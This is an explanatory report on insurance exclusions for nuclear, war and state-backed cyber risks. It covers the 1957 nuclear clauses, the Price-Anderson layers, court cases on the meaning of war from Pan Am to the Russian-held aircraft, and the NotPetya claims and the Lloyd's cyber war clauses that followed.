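PropertyCasualty360's *Nuclear Exclusion Clauses In Property Insurance Forms* reproduces the 1957 wording for fire policies. The clause excludes loss from nuclear reaction, nuclear radiation and radioactive contamination, "whether controlled or uncontrolled", so it applies to deliberate releases as well as accidents. It also excludes losses due to "any act or condition incident to" these events.

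The next part of the clause applies the exclusion whether the loss is "direct or indirect, proximate or remote", which displaces the proximate cause test. The exclusion also applies if an insured peril caused, contributed to or aggravated the nuclear loss. If an ordinary fire breaks open a container of radioactive material in a laboratory, the insurer pays for what burned but not for the contamination. Finally, a nuclear reaction does not count as an "explosion" or "smoke", so a policyholder cannot claim for it under either heading.

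A companion clause, the write-back, states that "fire" does not include a nuclear reaction but restores cover for direct loss by fire that results from one. For example, if a reactor accident starts a fire that does $300,000 of damage to a nearby warehouse, and fallout makes the building unusable until it undergoes a $2 million cleanup, the warehouse's fire insurer owes $300,000 for the fire damage and nothing for the cleanup.

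Not every line of business had the write-back. The boiler and machinery policies that McClure quoted excluded all loss from an accident caused by a nuclear reaction, with no exception for fire. Among current American forms, most of the Insurance Services Office's property forms still cover the resulting fire, but its equipment breakdown form lacks the exception.

Fire insurers also offered to sell back some contamination cover. A hospital with a radiation source, or a factory that used radioactive isotopes in its gauges, could buy an endorsement for sudden accidental contamination. The material had to be on the policyholder's own premises, which could not contain a reactor or reactor fuel. These insurers were more concerned about losses accumulating than about radioactivity itself. McClure explained that a spill of this kind could not add to losses from an outside source, so an insurer could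 treat it as a separate risk.

### The broad form liability exclusion

The liability exclusion came in two versions. Business policies received the "broad form" first, and personal policies, such as family car insurance, received a much shorter, one-paragraph version three months later, in June 1958. The broad form was narrower than its name suggests. Butler noted that its drafters could have made it far shorter if they had not wanted to leave a good deal of nuclear cover in ordinary policies.

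Both versions contain a paragraph that removes cover if the policyholder is also insured under a nuclear pool policy. A reactor operator's pool policy protected anyone who might be liable for an accident, so a policy bought by someone else could replace a business's ordinary cover with the pool's. The paragraph still applies after the pool has paid out its whole limit, so the ordinary policy does not take over. The broad form has a similar rule for policyholders who are entitled to government indemnity.

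Other parts of the broad form exclude a risk whether or not pool cover exists. An ordinary policy does not cover a business for nuclear harm from a facility the business owns or operates, or from spent fuel or waste it has handled. A plant that processes nuclear material counts as a facility once it holds over 250 grams of uranium-235, or over 25 grams of plutonium and uranium-233 combined. The drafters chose amounts well below those needed for a chain reaction. For several technical terms, they referred to the definitions in the Atomic Energy Act because the commission could change those by regulation, which would have left a fixed definition in the policy outdated.

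Uranium mines and most users of commercial isotopes stayed in the ordinary insurance market. Some suppliers also kept part of their cover. McClure gave the example of a manufacturer whose faulty valve causes a reactor accident. If the operator has a pool policy, the pool pays. If no nuclear policy exists, the manufacturer's own liability policy covers injuries to neighbours and damage to their property, but not damage to the reactor site.

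The current American form still treats suppliers in this way. PropertyCasualty360's *Nuclear Energy Liability Exclusion* (2009) contrasts a company that supplied parts to the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania with one that supplied Chernobyl. The supplier rule excludes only damage to the plant itself when the plant is American, but also excludes claims by people living nearby when it is outside the United States and Canada. This difference helps an American supplier less than it appears to, because Three Mile Island had a pool policy, and the form's paragraph on pool insurance would have removed the supplier's ordinary cover anyway.

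The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* states that all American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents because Price-Anderson covers the claims. This is a fair summary for someone who lives near a power station, but it leaves out workers' compensation, which did not carry the exclusion in McClure's time, and the cover that the broad form preserves. New York also never approved the exclusion for car liability insurance, and Massachusetts never approved it for the car cover that its law required.

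### Three Mile Island

The system faced its main American test in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. The pools had $140 million available. By the time Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and families with young children nearby to leave, the pools were ready to help with their living expenses. Adjusters advanced the money and asked families to return what they did not spend, and families returned several thousand dollars. The pools also compensated more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages and later settled a class action over economic losses. They paid about $71 million in total, including legal costs, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003.

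The accident also raised the question of whether the nuclear clause in homeowners' policies excluded burglaries of houses left empty by the evacuation. Several insurers told *The National Underwriter*, a trade publication, that it did not, reasoning that theft and vandalism were not a direct result of contamination.

That reading was generous, because the clause excluded indirect and remote losses, and a burglary in an evacuated town is at least arguably an indirect result of the accident. But people had left because of a threat of contamination, and their houses may never have been contaminated. The insurers' answers did not bind courts or other insurers. The later homeowners' form defines the nuclear hazard to include "any consequence" of reaction, radiation or contamination, which would make the same reading harder to defend.

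### Whether the exclusion should reach fusion

London insurers have their own nuclear clauses, which they have recently extended to fusion. Fusion joins light atoms together, whereas existing nuclear power stations use fission, which splits heavy ones. Companies are still trying to make fusion commercially useful. In August 2023 the Lloyd's Market Association's *Nuclear Energy Risks Exclusion (Insurance) Published* (2023) introduced a model clause, LMA5621, in response to developments in fusion. It is closely based on an older clause, NMA1975A, which insurers can still use.

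The clause, the Lloyd's Market Association's *Nuclear Energy Risks Exclusion*, includes fusion in its definitions. Nuclear material now includes tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, when a plant uses it for fusion, and anything that fusion makes radioactive. A nuclear reactor includes the structure where fusion starts. Ordinary insurers can still cover much of the construction work if they exclude irradiation and contamination, but this exemption from the clause becomes much narrower once nuclear material arrives. For the most radioactive part of a reactor, this narrowing can instead happen at the first plasma (the hot gas in which fusion takes place) if the local nuclear pool agrees.

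The clause also excludes any other property that the local pool is eligible to insure, but only to the extent that the pool requires. What the clause excludes can therefore change with the pool's rules, much as the American broad form depends on who has pool insurance.

Newfront's *Modernizing Lloyd's of London's Nuclear Risk Exclusions* argues that this treatment is wrong for fusion. Newfront, an insurance broker now owned by WTW, notes that the older exclusions assumed meltdowns and long-lived waste, whereas a fusion reaction cannot run away. It says that fusion companies struggle to find cover despite more than $13 billion of private investment, and that insurers in Bermuda and the American specialist market have been more flexible. As a broker, Newfront would benefit from a larger market. The absence of runaway reactions is a strong reason to expect a smaller worst-case accident, but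 contamination is still a risk because fusion plants can contain tritium and radioactive components.

A more serious problem is that fusion companies have no equivalent place to take the excluded risk. Pools and government backstops support fission, but the law firm Beale & Co points out that fusion has no comparable system. Some insurers are starting to fill the gap. The Lloyd's market launched NC Fusion in late 2025, and Insurance Times reports that the insurer Tokio Marine GX and Northcourt, a nuclear underwriting specialist, have partnered to insure fusion before it reaches commercial use.

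### Price-Anderson's layers today

Private insurance still pays first for an accident at a large American fission reactor, but most of the money beyond that layer now comes from other reactor owners. The table compares the amounts for a reactor that carries the maximum insurance.

| | 1957 | 1966 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | $60 million | $74 million | $500 million per site |
| Next layer | $500 million from the government | $486 million from the government | About $15 billion from reactor owners, plus a possible 5 percent surcharge |
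| Total | $560 million | $560 million | More than $16 billion |

The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes the second layer as self-insurance by the nuclear industry. If an accident causes more than $500 million of damage to the public, owners owe an equal share of the excess for each reactor of at least 100 megawatts, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors taking part, the maximum is about $15 billion. If that may not be enough, a court can approve a surcharge of up to 5 percent, or roughly $750 million more. Owners pay these "retrospective premiums" only after an accident, so the layer depends on whether they can raise the money then.

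Beyond this, the government has not promised a fixed amount, but Congress has committed to deciding whether further relief is necessary. In 2024, Congress extended the act to the end of 2065.

A single pool, American Nuclear Insurers, now sells all the private liability cover. It says its policy "dovetails closely" with the broad form exclusion. The $500 million limit still applies to the whole life of the policy. This limit is more than eight times the 1957 figure in nominal terms, but Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that the pool's maximum has not grown substantially after inflation.

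### What the premiums implied about risk

Setting the first nuclear premiums was close to guesswork, which Butler described as "flying by the seat of your pants". The pools' committees looked for other property that was extremely valuable and unlikely to suffer a loss, such as ocean liners and the suspension bridges around New York, but learned nothing conclusive. They also looked at stand-by loans, in which a bank charges a fee for promising to lend money if the customer needs it. Those fees were 0.25% to 0.5% a year, or $150,000 to $300,000 on $60 million.

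The pools quoted between $30,500 and $364,000 a year for $60 million of cover, depending on the reactor's type, use, power, location and containment. Even at the most pessimistic Brookhaven odds of once in 100,000 years, a $60 million loss would average only $600 a year. The highest quote was about 600 times that. Part of the difference covered expenses and smaller, likelier accidents, and part compensated insurers for putting so much money at risk.

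Later evidence suggests that insurers were right to be cautious. Trout cites a 1981 study which calculated that insurers' premiums implied serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for a year). The latest official estimate at the time, from the 1975 Rasmussen report, was once in 20,000. In a country with 100 reactors, such an accident would happen every four years on average at the insurers' rate and every 200 years at the official one. According to Trout, a 1992 review of actual events found that the insurers' figure was more accurate.

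This is good evidence that insurers did not simply accept official reassurance, but weaker evidence that they could forecast accidents. A premium includes expenses, profit and a charge for uncertainty, so inferring a probability from it requires deciding how much of the price represents expected losses. The early quotes at least partly reflected bank fees, and the pools planned to return money not spent on losses to policyholders after ten years, which made the eventual price lower than the quoted one. The pools' limits also capped their losses, so they could price their own layer well without knowing how large an accident might be. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, concludes more favourably that insurers have successfully priced the nuclear risk they bear.

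### Refusal or concentration

Private insurers covered some nuclear risk but refused large parts of it. The pools' $60 million was less than 1% of the Brookhaven report's $7 billion, and insurers wanted the government to take the rest. In 1968, liability cover was unavailable at any price for the explosion of an atomic weapon or for a supplier's nuclear damage to a customer's reactor.

The other reading, that insurers moved the risk into one place and capped it, explains more of the detail. Insurers offered more coverage for one reactor than they had offered for any other liability risk, and they complained when the government required too little of it. They also continued to cover radioactive materials under ordinary policies where an accident would stay small. If they had only wanted to avoid nuclear losses, they would not have needed an exclusion that depends on who else has insurance.

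The statutory cap was essential to this arrangement, though it mattered more to reactor companies than to insurers. Trout (2024) argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that limiting liability and assigning it to one party made the risk insurable, because insurers could keep their total exposure down and commit more money to a single policy. But the pools' own limits already fixed the most they could lose. McClure thought reactor companies might have refused to operate even with $560 million of protection if they could still have owed more.

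Concentration worked less well for a reactor's neighbours. Before 1957, a homeowner whose policy covered contamination could have claimed from their own insurer without showing that anyone else was responsible. Under the exclusion, they must claim against the reactor's insurance instead. This may make little difference in a small accident, as the quick payments after Three Mile Island suggest. In a very large one, they would share a limited fund with every other victim. Once claims seem likely to use more than 15 percent of the current fund, a federal court must approve a plan for who gets paid first.

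## War exclusions in marine, property and aviation insurance

Insurers once covered war as an ordinary peril. For more than 200 years, the London market insured ships on a standard form called the Lloyd's SG policy, which covered losses from enemies, men-of-war and "takings at sea" as well as from the dangers of the sea. Kilpatrick (2024), in *Revisiting the five powers war risk exclusion*, quotes a legal historian as saying that almost every marine insurance case decided before 1815 involved a loss to enemies.

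Insurers now exclude war from ordinary marine, property and aviation policies. Shipowners and airlines can buy much of that cover back from specialist insurers, at a separate price and with a separate limit. These specialist policies have their own exclusions, most importantly for war between the great powers.

### How war left the marine policy

London insurers began to separate war from other marine perils during the wars of the 18th and 19th centuries. They added a clause insuring the ship "free of capture and seizure", meaning the policy did not cover those losses. An owner who wanted that cover could buy it from any insurer willing to write a war policy.

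In 1898 the Lloyd's market resolved to make the clause standard in all marine policies. By then it excluded capture, seizure and detention, as well as the consequences of "hostilities or warlike operations", whether before or after a declaration of war. The ordinary policy still covered piracy. American insurers followed the London practice. An exclusion for the consequences of hostilities later defeated the claim for the ship torpedoed off Le Havre.

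Dividing the perils between two policies made it hard to tell which one covered a ship that vanished in wartime, because the ship may have hit a mine or foundered in a storm. During the Second World War, the American government insured war risks while commercial insurers kept the marine ones. The two sides eventually negotiated a bulk settlement and split some of the losses of missing ships equally.

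In 1937 Lloyd's circulated a revised clause that drew on the experience of the First World War. It applied to hostilities "whether there be a declaration of war or not" and added civil war, revolution, rebellion and insurrection.

The arrangement was also circular. The SG policy granted war cover, the exclusion removed it, and the separate war policy restored it by referring back to the exclusion. An English judge in 1970 called the process "tortuous and complex in the extreme". In the 1980s the London market replaced the SG policy with shorter clauses that list the insured marine perils and exclude war directly. A separate set of war and strikes clauses covers war.

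### What counts as a war

English courts give "war" the meaning business people would give it, whether or not a government has declared war. The leading case concerned a ship-hire contract that the owner could cancel "if war breaks out involving Japan". In the summer of 1937 Japan bombed Chinese cities and both sides suffered heavy casualties, but the British Foreign Office called the situation "indeterminate and anomalous" and would not say that a state of war existed. The Court of Appeal nevertheless held in 1939 that war had broken out, so the owner could cancel.

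Widespread violence does not by itself amount to a civil war. In *Spinney's v Royal Insurance* (1980), looters had damaged business premises in Beirut in the mid-1970s, and the insurers relied partly on an exclusion for civil war. They wanted British officials to state whether a civil war existed, but Mr Justice Mustill thought this was the wrong question, because the court had to decide what the policy meant. He reasoned that any war has sides, each with some coherence and common purpose. The fighting in Beirut was sporadic, and he could not separate those involved into distinct sides, so the civil war exclusion did not apply.

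Judges have disagreed about whether attacks by non-state groups count as war. After September 11, 2001, a cruise line claimed for cancelled bookings under a policy that covered acts of war, so a broad reading of the term would have helped the policyholder. The Court of Appeal rejected the claim on other grounds in 2004, but two of the judges discussed whether the attacks were acts of war. Lord Justice Rix doubted that it helped to think of war only as armed conflict between sovereign states. Lord Justice Ward did not believe that underwriters or their customers, watching the aircraft hit the towers, would have called the attack an act of war.

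### The hijacked Pan American jet

American courts have read "war" more narrowly in two disputes over exclusions. On September 6, 1970, two men acting for the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine (PFLP) hijacked a Pan American Boeing 747 over London. They made the crew fly to Beirut, where other PFLP members loaded explosives, and then to Cairo. The passengers got out before the explosives destroyed the aircraft.

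In *Pan American World Airways, Inc. v. Aetna Casualty & Surety Co* (Hays, 1974), the court had to decide which of the airline's insurers would pay. The all-risk policies covered the aircraft's full agreed value of about $24.3 million but excluded war and a list of related perils. A war policy from London, the only private market for aviation war cover, insured the same perils in identical words, up to about $14.2 million. The American government insured a further $9.8 million against some of them. Pan American had paid about $4.6 million for all-risk cover on its 747 fleet for most of 1970, but only about $191,000 for the London war cover.

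The airline would therefore recover nearly all its loss whatever the cause, and the insurers were mainly disputing which of them had to pay. The all-risk insurers argued that the hijacking fell under almost every term in the exclusion. During the 24-day trial, they called witnesses from several countries to testify about the history of the Middle East. The trial judge rejected every argument, and the appeals court upheld the decision.

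| Excluded cause | Why it did not describe the hijacking |
|---|---|
| War | War is a conflict between governments, and the PFLP was a political group |
| Warlike operations | The term does not extend to a political group that damages neutral civilian property far from the fighting, particularly for propaganda |
| Military or usurped power | The PFLP held territory only because Jordan's government tolerated it, and it was not acting as a power in Jordan when it seized an aircraft over London |
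| Insurrection | The insurers had not shown that an insurrection was under way in Jordan, or that one was the main cause of the loss |
| Riot | The hijacking involved no uproar or public disorder |
| Civil commotion | The term means a local disorder, and this hijacking crossed two continents |

The all-risk insurers lost partly because the court read ambiguous wording against them. They had also chosen old marine terms that had never described this kind of loss, even though better wording already existed. The government's policy on the same aircraft listed destruction by "any independent unit or individual engaged in irregular warfare".

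Not all insurers learned from the Pan American ruling. PropertyCasualty360's *Holiday Inns Inc. v. Aetna Ins. Co* (2022) reproduces a 1983 decision in which a New York federal court refused to apply the war exclusions in the hotel company's policy after armed groups damaged its hotel in Beirut. The company was negotiating that policy when the Pan American ruling came out.

### Rockets and a television series

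In the summer of 2014, Hamas fired rockets from Gaza into Israel, and Universal Cable Productions moved filming of its series *Dig* out of Jerusalem. Universal's policy covered imminent danger and terrorism but excluded war. According to Sams (2019), Universal and a sister company sought $7 million.

The insurer, Atlantic Specialty, had known about the filming in Israel and decided not to charge more or add an exclusion. When the claim arrived, its chief underwriting officer wrote that the loss was covered unless the company invoked the war exclusion. Two days after receiving the written claim, Atlantic refused to pay. In those two days its staff searched Google for news about Hamas and Israel and read one case, the Beirut hotel decision, in which the court ruled against the insurer.

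The trial judge sided with Atlantic, reasoning that an ordinary person would easily call the 2014 conflict a war. A federal appeals court reversed that ruling in *Universal Cable Productions, LLC v. Atlantic Specialty Insurance Company* (Tashima, 2019). A California statute requires courts to use a term's specialised meaning if an industry has established one and both parties should have known about it. The court held that in insurance, "war" and "warlike action by a military force" both require hostilities between governments that are sovereign in law or at least in fact, and that Hamas was not sovereign in either sense.

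Atlantic lost even though the court declined to read ambiguous wording against either side. The general rule is to read it against the insurer, but Universal's own broker had supplied the exclusions, taken from a standard Insurance Services Office form.

The most debatable part of the decision is the finding about Hamas. Hamas had won a majority in the Palestinian legislature in 2006, and in Gaza it collected revenue and set up courts of a sort. But it had agreed in June 2014 to give up any formal role in government, and the United States had never recognised it as a government. Kilpatrick points out that the court treated recognition as a matter for the American government. The English court took almost the opposite approach in the Japanese case, finding that there was a war even though the Foreign Office would not acknowledge one.

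The decision did not settle the whole claim, because the appeals court sent a third exclusion, for insurrection, rebellion and revolution, back to the trial judge. That exclusion was the one with anti-concurrent causation wording.

In both American cases the insurer knew exactly what had happened and still could not bring it within the exclusion, because the exclusion depended on what sort of organisation was responsible. (The same problem is worse for cyberattacks by states, where the attacker may be unknown.)

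### Buying back war cover for aircraft

Aviation insurers now use an exclusion that depends much less on who the attacker is. The standard clause, reproduced in AXA's *War, Hi-Jacking and other Perils Exclusion Clause AVN 48B* (2003), begins with traditional war risks such as war, invasion, civil war and rebellion. It also excludes the hostile use of nuclear weapons, strikes and riots, political or terrorist acts, sabotage, government seizure, and hijacking. The exclusion applies to terrorist acts "whether or not" the people responsible are agents of a sovereign power. Under this wording, the all-risk insurers in the Pan American case would almost certainly have won.

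Airlines then buy back most of what the clause removes, either through a separate war policy or through a write-back in the original one. Jones Day's *What Is War?* (2014), a guide for policyholders, warns that a write-back may cover only damage to the aircraft or only some liabilities, and may define the same words differently from the main policy. Write-backs also generally exclude hostile nuclear detonations.

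Insurers can also withdraw a write-back quickly. Within days of the September 11 attacks, they gave notice to cancel airlines' war cover for injury and damage to third parties, and they later restored it with much lower limits. The replacement wording, *AVN 52E* (2001), is dated September 20 and lets either side cancel the cover on seven days' notice. After a hostile nuclear detonation anywhere that the clause applies, the insurer can cancel cover for the separate perils of riots, terrorism, sabotage, seizure or hijacking on 48 hours' notice.

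### The aircraft stranded in Russia

The largest test of the division between all-risk and war cover began in February 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine. Western leasing companies demanded back the aircraft they had leased to Russian airlines, but the airlines did not return them. The High Court's *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (2025), an official summary of the English judgment, puts the insured value of the 147 aircraft and various engines in the case at over $4.5 billion. The trial ran over five months and involved more than 50 barristers.

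As in the Pan American case, the companies had bought both war-risk and all-risk cover, and each group of insurers blamed a cause that the other covered. The war-risk insurers argued that the airlines had made a commercial decision to keep the aircraft, which would be an all-risk loss. The all-risk insurers argued that the Russian government was responsible, which would be a war-risk loss because war policies cover confiscation, seizure, restraint and detention by a government as well as combat.

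The leasing company AerCap had a financial reason to prefer recovering its losses from the all-risk insurers. The war section of its policy limited the insurers' total liability to $1.2 billion (Butcher, 2025, *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims*), but AerCap had sought about $2 billion under the all-risk section (Claims Journal, 2026).

Butcher decided that the companies had lost the aircraft on March 10, 2022, when Russian legislation banned their export. The cause was an act of government, so the war-risk insurers had to pay. He also held that Western sanctions did not prevent payment. AerCap won $1.035 billion for 116 aircraft and 15 engines, according to PropertyCasualty360's *UK court permits war risk insurers to appeal Russia jet ruling* (2026). Several other claimants settled during the trial.

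The judgment is not yet final, because the Court of Appeal gave Fidelis, Lloyd's and Chubb permission to appeal on March 31, 2026, according to 7KBW's *War risks insurers permission to appeal in AerCap Ireland Ltd v AIG*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, AerCap's solicitors, set out the grounds in *Russian Aircraft Policy Claims* (2026). The insurers argue, among other things, that an aircraft is not a total loss until its owner has no more than a "mere chance" of recovering it, whereas Butcher had asked whether recovery was more likely than not. They also dispute the scope of AerCap's policy, which was meant to pay when the airlines' own insurance did not. The interest Butcher ordered on top of the award, about $240 million according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, is also at stake.

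A second trial began in October 2026 over the insurance that the Russian airlines had arranged. According to Law360's *New Russia Aircraft Trial Tests Claims Against Reinsurers*, the reinsurers argue that Russian law prevents the leasing companies from claiming against them directly.

War cover has worked in this case, in that a court has ordered specialist insurers to pay AerCap more than $1 billion for a loss that its ordinary policy excluded. But AerCap has spent years in litigation to establish which policy applied, even though it had bought both.

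### The Strait of Hormuz in March 2026

Marine war insurers also limit their exposure by keeping the right to cancel at short notice. Under The Swedish Club's *Club Clauses for War Risk Insurance 2026* (2025), either side can cancel war cover on seven days' notice. The insurer agrees to reinstate it if the two sides settle on a new premium or new conditions before the notice expires. A cancellation notice therefore often starts a negotiation over price. If war breaks out, an insurer that set its premium in peacetime does not have to keep providing cover at that premium for the rest of the year.

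Insurers used this right when fighting broke out between Iran, the United States and Israel in 2026. Gard, Skuld, NorthStandard, the London P&I Club and the American Club published notices dated March 1 that ended certain war cover in Iranian waters and the Gulf from March 5, according to Reuters' *Ship insurers cancel war risk cover due to Iran conflict* (2026). These protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs are mutual insurers that cover shipowners' liabilities, such as injuries to crew and pollution. S&P Global reported that all 12 clubs in the International Group, which insures about 90 percent of the world's ocean-going tonnage, gave 72 hours' notice on parts of their war cover.

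The decision started with reinsurers, as it had with terrorism in 2002. West P&I told shipowners in *The Straits of Hormuz Guidance to Members* that its reinsurers had cancelled first. The guidance also shows that the withdrawal was narrower than many headlines suggested. The new exclusion applied to cover outside the mutual, such as policies for companies that charter ships, and left West's main mutual cover unaffected.

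Within days, cover was available again as a separate purchase. West arranged a facility for affected members to buy it back, and Skuld was preparing one when it gave notice. On March 5, the day the cancellations took effect, the International Union of Marine Insurance said other insurers were still selling war cover one voyage at a time (Schuler, 2026, *Insurers Say War Cover Still Available for Gulf Voyages*).

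Before the fighting, war cover for a ship's hull in the Gulf cost around 0.25 percent of the ship's value, according to S&P Global. Afterwards, one market participant was seeing rates of up to 1 percent for seven days' cover that did not include passage through the strait. For a $100 million tanker, that is an increase from about $250,000 to as much as $1 million.

Insurers could cancel even the cover that owners had bought back. On March 12, Beveridge (2026) told members of the UK P&I Club in *Extension of Cover for War Liabilities in the Persian/Arabian Gulf* that the club's reinsurers were cancelling, at 24 hours' notice, the write-back for ships passing through the strait. The club gave its members the same notice. So although insurers described war cover as available throughout, a shipowner planning a passage for the following week could not be sure that a particular policy would still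 apply.

Aviation insurers handled the same conflict with less disruption. Rosanes (2026) reports in *How aviation war risk cover survived the Middle East conflict intact* that they mostly negotiated higher premiums with airlines and did not issue formal notices excluding the region. Rosanes attributes this to their experience with Russia and Ukraine, which gave them a model to follow.

### War between the great powers

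Marine war cover ends automatically if the largest military powers fight each other, so the customer has no chance to renegotiate. Under the Swedish Club's clauses, war between any two of the United Kingdom, the United States, France, Russia and China ends cover without notice, even without a formal declaration.

The clauses also exclude losses arising from such a war, which has a different effect from ending cover when the war begins. Suppose Britain and Russia go to war in the Baltic, and the next day a militia in an unrelated conflict hits an insured ship in the Red Sea. The exclusion might not apply, because the loss did not arise from the war between Britain and Russia. But the owner would still have no war cover, because all of it ended when that war began.

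British and American insurers had introduced automatic termination by 1949, when the list had four countries and did not include China. The chairman of the United States Maritime Commission told Congress that year that insurers could not afford to provide wartime cover because enemy action was unpredictable and large in scale, and threatened concentrations of valuable property. The clause also gave governments a clear point at which to start their own wartime schemes.

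Insurers took longer to choose which countries the clause would name. A 1959 version ended cover if any member of NATO went to war with China or any member of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. Insurers abandoned it within two years. The 1961 version listed five powers but counted the whole British Commonwealth, including India, with Britain. India and China fought a border war in 1962, which, according to a textbook that Kilpatrick cites, automatically ended war cover for ships at the time of the Cuban Missile Crisis. By 1963 insurers had removed the Commonwealth from the clause. Kilpatrick suggests that the border war may have been one reason, along with the growing number of Commonwealth countries.

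No British or American court has yet interpreted the five-powers clause. Kilpatrick reads the word "between" as requiring at least two of the listed countries to fight on opposite sides. On that reading, neither Russia's invasion of Ukraine nor the American conflict with Iran triggered the clause, because Russia was the only listed power fighting in Ukraine and no listed power opposed the United States in the Iran conflict. Sabotage, drone attacks or cyber operations between two of the powers would be harder to classify than the Japanese case, in which the court could rely on months of bombing and heavy casualties.

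In January 2023 the American Institute of Marine Underwriters extended the exclusion by publishing, at its members' request, a five-powers clause for several kinds of marine policy. The institute explained that claims from a war between these powers might be "beyond the resources of any insurer", or even of the whole industry.

Insurers are also reluctant to cover war on land. Standard property policies exclude it, and in the University of Exeter's case the exclusion still applied to a bomb dropped almost 80 years earlier. Similarly, AerCap's specialist policy covers spare parts against war, invasion and civil war only while they are travelling by air or sea, not while they are in a warehouse.

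The difference makes sense if insurers worry mainly about accumulation, meaning many losses from the same event. Ships and aircraft can usually leave or avoid a war zone, and insurers can charge more for those that stay. Buildings cannot move, and a bombing campaign can destroy thousands of them in one city. Private insurers therefore sell cover for local wars at sea and in the air, which they reprice as the fighting changes, but exclude general war on land and war between the great powers.

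## Exclusions for state-backed cyberattacks

A state-backed cyberattack is one that a government carries out or directs. Since March 31, 2023, Lloyd's has required its insurers to exclude the most damaging of these attacks from standalone cyber policies, which mainly cover computer attacks and failures. The requirement followed a dispute over whether the war exclusion in ordinary property policies applied to such attacks.

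### NotPetya

In 2017 hackers broke into the systems of the company behind M.E.Doc, accounting software that businesses in Ukraine used to send tax data to the government. They hid a back door in the software's updates. On June 27 malware known as NotPetya spread through the software, encrypting files and leaving computers unusable. It displayed a ransom demand, but most victims could not recover their files.

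NotPetya entered the American drug company Merck's network through a server in its Ukraine office. The malware infected about 10,000 of Merck's machines within 90 seconds and eventually more than 40,000, according to the New Jersey Appellate Division's *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023). NotPetya reached at least 64 countries, including Russia, where it hit the oil producer Rosneft.

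In February 2018 the British government blamed the Russian military for the attack, and the White House (2018) did the same, calling it part of an effort to destabilise Ukraine. Fortune (2018) reported that Russia denied responsibility and pointed out that Russian computers were infected too. In October 2020 an American grand jury indicted six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, according to the US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020).

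*War, Terrorism, and Catastrophe in Cyber Insurance* (Bateman, 2020) puts the total loss from NotPetya at about $10 billion, of which about $3 billion was insured. Only $0.3 billion of the insured loss fell on affirmative cyber cover, and the other $2.7 billion fell on silent cover, mostly in property policies. Artemis' *Merck & silent cyber impacts drove Petya industry loss* puts the insured loss slightly higher, at just under $3.3 billion, and attributes about $2 billion of it to Merck.

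"Silent" only loosely describes Merck's property policies, which expressly counted the corruption of computer data as physical damage. They also covered business interruption when a malicious act against Merck stopped its computers from working. But they had no specific wording for cyberattacks by governments, so the insurers relied on the war exclusion.

### Merck's claim

Merck claimed more than $1.4 billion, according to K&L Gates' *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders* (2023). Its 26 all-risk property policies together provided up to $1.75 billion above a $150 million deductible. The policies excluded "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its armed forces or its agents. Many insurers settled during the case, but eight were still disputing about $699 million at the time of the appeal.

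The trial court ruled for Merck on December 6, 2021, though news reports usually date the decision to early 2022. The judge reasoned that insurers knew governments were carrying out cyberattacks but had left their wording virtually unchanged for years, so Merck could expect the exclusion to apply only to traditional warfare.

On appeal, the insurers conceded that "warlike" might not describe NotPetya, but argued that "hostile" covered any government action showing ill will or a desire to harm. In May 2023 the Appellate Division rejected this reading because New Jersey courts interpret exclusions narrowly. It held that the exclusion required military action. NotPetya had spread through a civilian software company to civilian customers, so the exclusion did not apply, and the court did not have to decide whether Russia had carried out the attack.

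The court found support in older cases. Courts had applied war exclusions to a fire at a milk plant near Saigon, which started when a military flare drifted onto the plant, and to a chemical company's liability to soldiers exposed to Agent Orange in Vietnam. Both losses came directly from military operations. By contrast, when two merchant ships collided in a wartime convoy, a court blamed faulty navigation and treated the collision as an ordinary marine loss.

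The most debatable part of the ruling is its description of NotPetya as "wholly outside the context of any armed conflict or military objective". The White House had linked the attack to the conflict in Ukraine, and the six people later charged were military officers. The court gave more weight to the civilian target than to the attacker. It declined to define which cyberattacks the exclusion might cover, so an insurer could still try to apply it, for example, to an attack on an army's supply system during an invasion.

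The New Jersey Supreme Court agreed to hear the case in July 2023. Merck and the insurers settled on January 3, 2024, just before oral argument, according to Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends 'Warlike' Act Claim* (2024). The terms are confidential. In a similar dispute, Zurich refused a claim for more than $100 million from the food company Mondelez, arguing that NotPetya was warlike, according to Brookings' *How the NotPetya attack is reshaping cyber insurance*. That case also settled, so neither dispute produced a ruling from a state's highest court.

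### The Lloyd's requirement

London insurers began replacing the old wording before any court ruled on it. On November 25, 2021, eleven days before Merck's first victory, the Lloyd's Market Association's *Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion Clauses* (2021) introduced four model clauses for standalone cyber policies.

In Market Bulletin Y5381, dated August 16, 2022, Lloyd's required every standalone cyber policy from March 31, 2023 to exclude losses from state-backed attacks that significantly impair a state, and losses from war if the policy did not already exclude them. Clifford Chance's *Lloyd's cyber war exclusion* (2023) notes that Lloyd's could agree exceptions. The clause also had to define its key terms and address attribution, or how to decide who carried out an attack.

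In a later bulletin, *State backed cyber attack wordings* (2024), Lloyd's chief underwriting officer explained that state-backed attacks may be designed to cause widespread failures, because a government may attack to disrupt another country. Not every state-backed attack threatens many policyholders at once, and other events can do so too. Bateman cites an industry scenario in which global malware causes up to $193 billion of losses, almost twenty times as much as NotPetya.

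### The four model clauses

In January 2023 the Lloyd's Market Association replaced all four clauses with new versions, each in two forms, A and B. Only the A form includes a paragraph on attribution. An insurer that uses a B form must show Lloyd's how it will resolve attribution or why it does not need to (*Cyber War & Cyber Operation Clauses Updated*, 2023).

The strictest clause, *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1* (2023), excludes all cyber operations by states, in war or peace. The most generous, *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* (2023), restores cover for computers outside the worst-hit country. All four clauses exclude war itself.

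| Clause | State cyberattacks excluded in 2021 | State cyberattacks excluded since 2023 | State cyberattacks still covered since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 1 (LMA5564) | All | All | None |
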